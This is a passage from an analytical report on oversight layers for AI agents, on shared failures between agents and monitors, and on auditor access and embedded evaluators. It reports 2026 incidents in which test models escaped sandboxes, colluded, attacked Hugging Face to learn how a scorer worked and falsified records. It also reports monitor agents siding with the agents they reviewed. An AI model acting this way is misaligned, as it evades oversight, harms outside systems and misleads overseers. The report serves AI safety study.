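Software and machines can share the procedure for making decisions, but not most of the knowledge that goes into them.

| Part of the layer | For a cloud service | For a robot | Can both use the same part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | Propose, check, carry out, record | The same, with checks throughout the movement | Mostly |
| Approvals and signed records | Who approved which change | Who approved which movement | Yes |
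| Description of an action | Operation, resource and settings | Skill, target, force and speed | The format only |
| Gate | The service rejects other credentials | The motors accept commands only through the layer | No |
| Evidence of the current state | Queries to the service | Cameras, force sensors and position sensors | No |
| Time available | Often a tenth of a second or more | Sometimes under a millisecond | No |
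| Fallback | Usually refusing the change | A controller or procedure for that machine | No |

*GURU* (2026), a design for automating mission-critical engineering and operations, has a similar structure. It places a rules engine between learned agents and a verified component, which can be a validated solver for a calculation or an algorithm that detects and avoids obstacles. The pattern is therefore general, but engineers have to supply the verified component, which provides the safety.

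Engineers can often describe a machine's dangers in numbers, such as a maximum force or a minimum distance. Office work is much harder to check this way, because it's difficult to define numerically whether sharing a customer record serves a proper purpose. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which covers the validation stage in the broker's system, compares its check with the safety monitors on physical controllers. Those monitors usually enforce formal limits on the machine's state, while the paper's check makes a probabilistic judgment about what a cloud change means.

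Refusal isn't always a safe fallback in software either. Suppose an agent replaces a firewall rule by deleting the old rule and then adding a stricter one. If the layer allows the deletion and the broker fails before the addition, the network may be left with neither rule. The layer could require one certificate for both steps if the service can apply them together. If it can't, someone has to write a recovery step specific to that firewall to restore the old rule.

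## Who can run the layer, and what access do they need?

Someone has to write that recovery step, hold the broker's keys and decide who may change its rules. In the office example, the sales department runs both the agent and the layer and wants the export to go through. Moving the layer to another machine wouldn't help if the department's administrator can log in to that machine and switch the layer off.

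### What a separate layer can still share with the agent

A layer can run as separate software on separate hardware and still depend on the same people and suppliers as the agent.

| What they share | One event that could defeat both |
|---|---|
| Operator | A manager who wants to close a deal loosens the agent's instructions and the layer's rules. |
| Administrator | A thief gets one password that opens both systems. |
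| Cloud provider | A fault in the provider's login service lets a stranger into both. |
| Model supplier | An update leaves the agent and a model-based monitor open to the same planted instruction. |

Some dependencies shared by the agent and the layer are harmless. If an outage stops both, no message goes out and the customer list is safe. Sharing is dangerous when the same event can make the agent misbehave and keep the layer from detecting the misbehavior.

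### Two checks that fail together

Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure and have a simple way to estimate its effect. Suppose two checks examine every outgoing message, and each misses 1 per cent of leaks. If their misses are independent, both miss the same leak 0.01 per cent of the time (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001).

Now suppose a tenth of each check's misses have a cause that affects both. Let *q* be the rate at which each check fails and β the fraction of failures that they share. When failures are rare,

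> P(both fail) ≈ β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)²

The shared part is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and the independent part is 0.009² = 0.000081. Their sum is about 0.11 per cent, nearly eleven times the figure for independent checks.

| Fraction of failures shared | Leaks that pass both checks, per million |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| 1% | 198 |
| 10% | 1,081 |
| 50% | 5,025 |
| All | 10,000 |

Adding a third check with the same shared weakness would only reduce the 1,081 leaks to about 1,001, because the shared cause defeats all three. Keeping two checks and cutting the shared fraction from 10 to 1 per cent would reduce the leaks to 198. A company with two checks may therefore gain more by separating them than by buying a third.

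### A monitor built on the agent's own model

The same calculation applies if one of the checks is the agent's own judgment. The agent should ignore a planted instruction, and the monitor should catch the resulting action if it doesn't. Suppose each fails 1 per cent of the time and they share a tenth of their failures. The monitor then misses 1 per cent of all attacks, but about 11 per cent of those that fool the agent (0.1081 per cent divided by 1 per cent). Testing the monitor on a random sample of attacks would show only the 1 per cent rate. To measure the 11 per cent rate, a company would have to test the monitor on attacks that had already fooled the agent.

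The fraction of one tenth is only an illustration. Two copies of one model could well share more of their failures, since wording that misleads one may also mislead the other. The formula also describes failures that happen by chance, but an attacker can search for text that misleads both copies. Using another company's model for the monitor removes some shared causes of failure, but probably not all if both companies trained on much the same public text. Fixed rules share less with the agent than any language model does, and they supplied nearly all the security in the *Kairos* tests.

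### Is oversight by permission independent?

Some writers think that who operates a layer matters more than its error rate. Sawaf (2026) argues in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, a philosophy-of-science preprint, that governing requires two parties, as refereeing does. A football team that judges its own match isn't refereeing at all. AI companies run safety checks on their own computers and under their own authority, so one party fills both roles. Sawaf thinks outside regulators face the same problem, because they learn about AI systems through the companies' reports and can oversee them only as far as the companies cooperate.

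Sawaf also makes the common-cause argument in words. If an AI system that evaluates its own behaviour drifts, its evaluation drifts too. But the preprint's test is pass or fail, and partial coverage counts as none, which is too strict for most security decisions. A monitor that stops 89 per cent of the attacks that fool the agent protects many customers, even if the agent's supplier runs it.

This objection doesn't answer a separate point about legitimacy. Sawaf grants that an internal check might catch nearly everything, with better access than any outsider will ever have. The supplier still couldn't give the company independent grounds for believing that the check worked that well. Making the check more accurate wouldn't change this, just as a skilled auditor on a firm's payroll can't produce an independent audit of that firm.

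Sawaf proposes a judgment layer between the AI system and its user interface. It would inspect incoming requests and outgoing responses and actions. Someone other than the system's operator would build and host it, it would be accountable to public authorities, and outsiders could inspect its decisions. The design has no technical specification or tests yet.

The layer would miss an upload from a shell, which doesn't pass through a user interface. Someone also has to install the layer. If the operator is allowed to refuse, the layer depends on the same permission that Sawaf objects to. A law could compel the operator to install it, but the operator would still control the machine and could route actions around the layer.

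### What outsiders can't check from outside

Independence is of little use to an auditor who can't examine anything. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

- **Black-box.** The auditor sends inputs to the system and reads the outputs.
- **Grey-box.** The auditor also gets some internal information, such as the probabilities that the model gives to possible next words.
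- **White-box.** The auditor can examine the model's internal numbers and train it further.
- **Outside-the-box.** The auditor gets the code, documents, training data, deployment details or results of internal tests.

Auditors can find a failure by asking a finite number of questions, but they can't rule one out without further assumptions. White-box methods let them search more efficiently, and further training can bring out harmful abilities that the developer had suppressed. Auditors can use outside-the-box information to decide where to look and to judge whether the developer acted responsibly on what it already knew.

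Casper and colleagues point out that black-box access also doesn't let an auditor study a system's filters separately from the rest of the system. This limits audits of governance layers. Suppose an auditor asks the office agent to send out the customer list, and nothing goes out. The auditor can't tell whether the model declined or the layer blocked the message, and if the model declined, the auditor has learned nothing about the layer. To test the layer, the auditor needs a way to submit the forbidden action to it directly, which the operator has to provide.

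*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system being audited. The two positions are compatible, since a minimum needn't be sufficient. When a company has a written rule against exports, an auditor can attempt one to see whether the layer blocks it as the company intended. But a developer who knows the tests in advance can change how the system responds to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

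Deeper access creates a risk of leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses through an interface that doesn't release the model, or in a secure room at the developer's premises. They cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors to nuclear sites, as a precedent. But the developer controls both the interface and the building, so auditors who want deeper access often have to accept more of the dependence that worries Sawaf, at least until a law gives them a right of entry.

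### Boundaries that people believed were closed

Several incidents in 2026 tested an assumption behind much of this work, that an agent in an isolated environment stays there. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported that in July, models undergoing cybersecurity tests got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. In August, OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026) reported that two outside testing partners had also found models acting beyond the intended limits of a test. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had also reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed, and had then entered other organisations' real systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going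 rogue*.

These incidents show that capable organisations can be wrong about whether an environment is closed. Moving the tests to another organisation didn't solve the problem, since outside partners had it too. The incidents don't give a failure rate for isolation, and some of the tests used lowered safeguards, so the models weren't running as they would for ordinary customers. *Kairos* assumes that the agent has no other way out, and a company that relies on its guarantees has to keep testing that assumption.

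### What METR's investigators had to work with

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the access OpenAI gave outsiders to examine the Hugging Face incident. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

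The investigators couldn't run the internal research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They had no direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure, though they could ask for more data. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from what the report notes.

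For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators questioned whether these were complete, OpenAI shared nearly 1,200 transcripts from a broader search, some of which the investigators already had. They then picked 100 messages at random and looked in their transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the transcripts contained a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the main message board, which an outsider couldn't have done with the transcripts alone.

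| Question | What METR could conclude |
|---|---|
| Did agents that should have been isolated work together? | Yes. About 1,200 exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. |
| Why did they attack Hugging Face? | Mainly, it seems, to learn how the automated scorer in their test worked. |
| Did they falsify their records? | Yes, on a small scale, in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts. |
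| Did they delete or rewrite any messages? | Probably not, but METR couldn't rule it out. |
| Was this part of a wider pattern, and how did it arise in training? | Outside the scope. |
| Were OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs effective? | Outside the scope. |

The answer about deleted messages is uncertain partly because OpenAI did not copy the messages until 20 July. It has said that by 19 July agents had administrator rights on the system that held them, so the kind of agent the evidence concerned had access to it before it was copied.

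The investigation also used a monitor that shared a model with some of the agents it examined. The three investigators had far too much text to read in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. These analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive, and another, asked to review the same action, suggested that the first might have made it sound too worrying. METR didn't catch the model lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

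This case doesn't give a value for β. METR had already found AI agents unreliable at such work, so some of the errors would probably have occurred with any model. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's errors with those of an unrelated model, on transcripts that people had also read, would help separate the two causes.

An evaluator can also depend on a developer's money and goodwill, and if it can get access only by invitation, it has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR stands by its conclusions, but it disclosed that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected its judgment calls during drafting and redaction.

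In July, METR had described what a thorough investigation of this kind would need. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the list includes the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data. At OpenAI, the investigators got the interviews and most of the transcripts, but not access to the main model.

### Evaluators inside the companies

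Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised more regular access through embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company. This could be useful because outsiders with internal access have already found faults in both companies' working monitors that the developers had missed. In an early pilot between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found several new weaknesses, one of which could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. METR also lists a three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring in March, which found several new vulnerabilities.

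OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary and couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified the fixes.

AI companies and evaluators have negotiated over who controls publication. METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to post the results of a June evaluation. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed editorial freedom for evaluators, but Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that as late as 5 October both were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

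The terms Anthropic announced on 15 October are more generous. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR may question a redaction in public. Other evaluators start with less access, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish.

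OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November.

| Organisation | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone could detect it |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Review the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests |
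| Goodfire | Analyse models' internal workings during training |

These are short, defined projects. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project by a team of six, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. The blogger thezvi welcomes the work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that it falls well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged. For example, the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and none of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

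Apollo may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, so readers at least know where evidence is missing.

In both schemes, the company being evaluated chooses its evaluators. Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, a business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

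### What the law requires

Companies can withdraw voluntary access, so legal duties could offer a firmer basis for it. The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires systems it classes as high-risk to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and providers must give authorities the logs under their control on a reasoned request. The design of these systems must also let people oversee them while they run, including by stopping them safely. The organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it.

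These duties cover only high-risk agents. An agent that screens job applicants would generally be high-risk, while one that sends notes about meetings probably wouldn't be. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties have been postponed until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

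In the United States, Anthropic backed transparency bills including Illinois's SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to The Decoder. Transparency duties mostly give outsiders documents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since written that such bills are no longer enough. He wants mandatory testing by qualified third parties and a government agency that can block or withdraw a dangerous model. That power would apply to a whole model, so it wouldn't stop an approved model from sending a forbidden email. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI's assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but that agreement is voluntary.

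### Reading records and stopping actions

These arrangements differ in whether they give access to a running system or only to an account of it.

| Arrangement | What the overseer can examine | Access to live state and actions |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report | Internal documents, written answers and interviews | No |
| METR's August 2026 investigation at OpenAI | Messages, transcripts and interviews | No |
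| METR's embedded work at OpenAI | Saved versions of a model, recorded runs and monitoring records | It can test the saved versions, but the records are of past actions |
| METR's embedded work at Anthropic | Internal systems, with some exclusions | Possibly, where the company's own risk assessors have it |
| Transparency laws | Reports and other documents | No |
| EU logging duty | Logs | No, unless someone reads them as the system writes them |
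| EU human-oversight duty | The running system | Yes, with the power to interrupt it |

Only the last of these types of access clearly includes the power to stop an agent, and the agent's user appoints the people who have it. An evaluator with the other types can test a governance layer or find out why it failed, but can't act as one without the power to block an action.

Whoever runs the layer at the office company needs to receive the agent's events before they take effect and to control a gate that the agent can't avoid, such as the database's credentials. The sales department shouldn't run the layer. The company's security team could, if it reports to someone other than the head of sales and has its own administrator accounts. An outside firm could also run it, but it would then be able to read customer records and halt the company's work.

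Whoever audits the layer needs different powers. An auditor should be able to submit forbidden test actions, compare the layer's log with the database provider's, and report to someone the sales department can't overrule. The auditor doesn't need the power to stop the agent. METR's work at Anthropic can't replace this audit, even if the office agent runs on Claude, because METR can't examine customer data.
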